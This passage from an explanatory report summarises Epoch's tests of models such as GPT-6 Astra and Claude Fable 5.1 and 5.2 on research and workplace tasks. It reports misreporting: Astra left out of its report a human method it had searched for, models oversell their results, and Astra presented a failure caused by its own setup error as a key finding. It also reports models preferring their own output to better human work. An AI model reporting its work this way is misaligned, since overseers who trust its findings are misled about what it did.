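Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better on this task than models would have a year earlier. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 on Epoch's index of general capability and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 166. Astra also did better on the research task, though mostly because it already knew the human method. Its report did not mention that method, even though Astra had searched for it by name while working. Overselling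 has persisted as models have become more competent, but without comparable reports from older models, nobody can tell whether it has grown.

Epoch also tested models on the kinds of work its employees do. The October version gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it.

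One of the mistakes would have been easy to miss in a finished report. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer who read only the findings would have believed something false about the tested models and would not have known about the mistake behind it. This may well have been an honest error, since Astra could have misunderstood its own experiment, but it would have misled a trusting reader as much as a deliberate misreport.

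Trust also followed competence in one small part of this test. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. A chart is much easier to delegate than a research finding because it can be quickly compared with its data.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. If the two versions of the test are comparable, Anthropic's best model had improved considerably within a few weeks and OpenAI's had not. The two models were roughly level on Epoch's capability index, so an employer who chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in the quality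 of their work.

In the November test, the models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch had judged better, which is the harmful form of self-preference. A mistaken standard could cause this without anything like vanity. A model that rates crowded charts highly will draw them and then prefer them to a designer's cleaner version. Asking such a model to review its own draft would not help much, because it would apply the same standard again.
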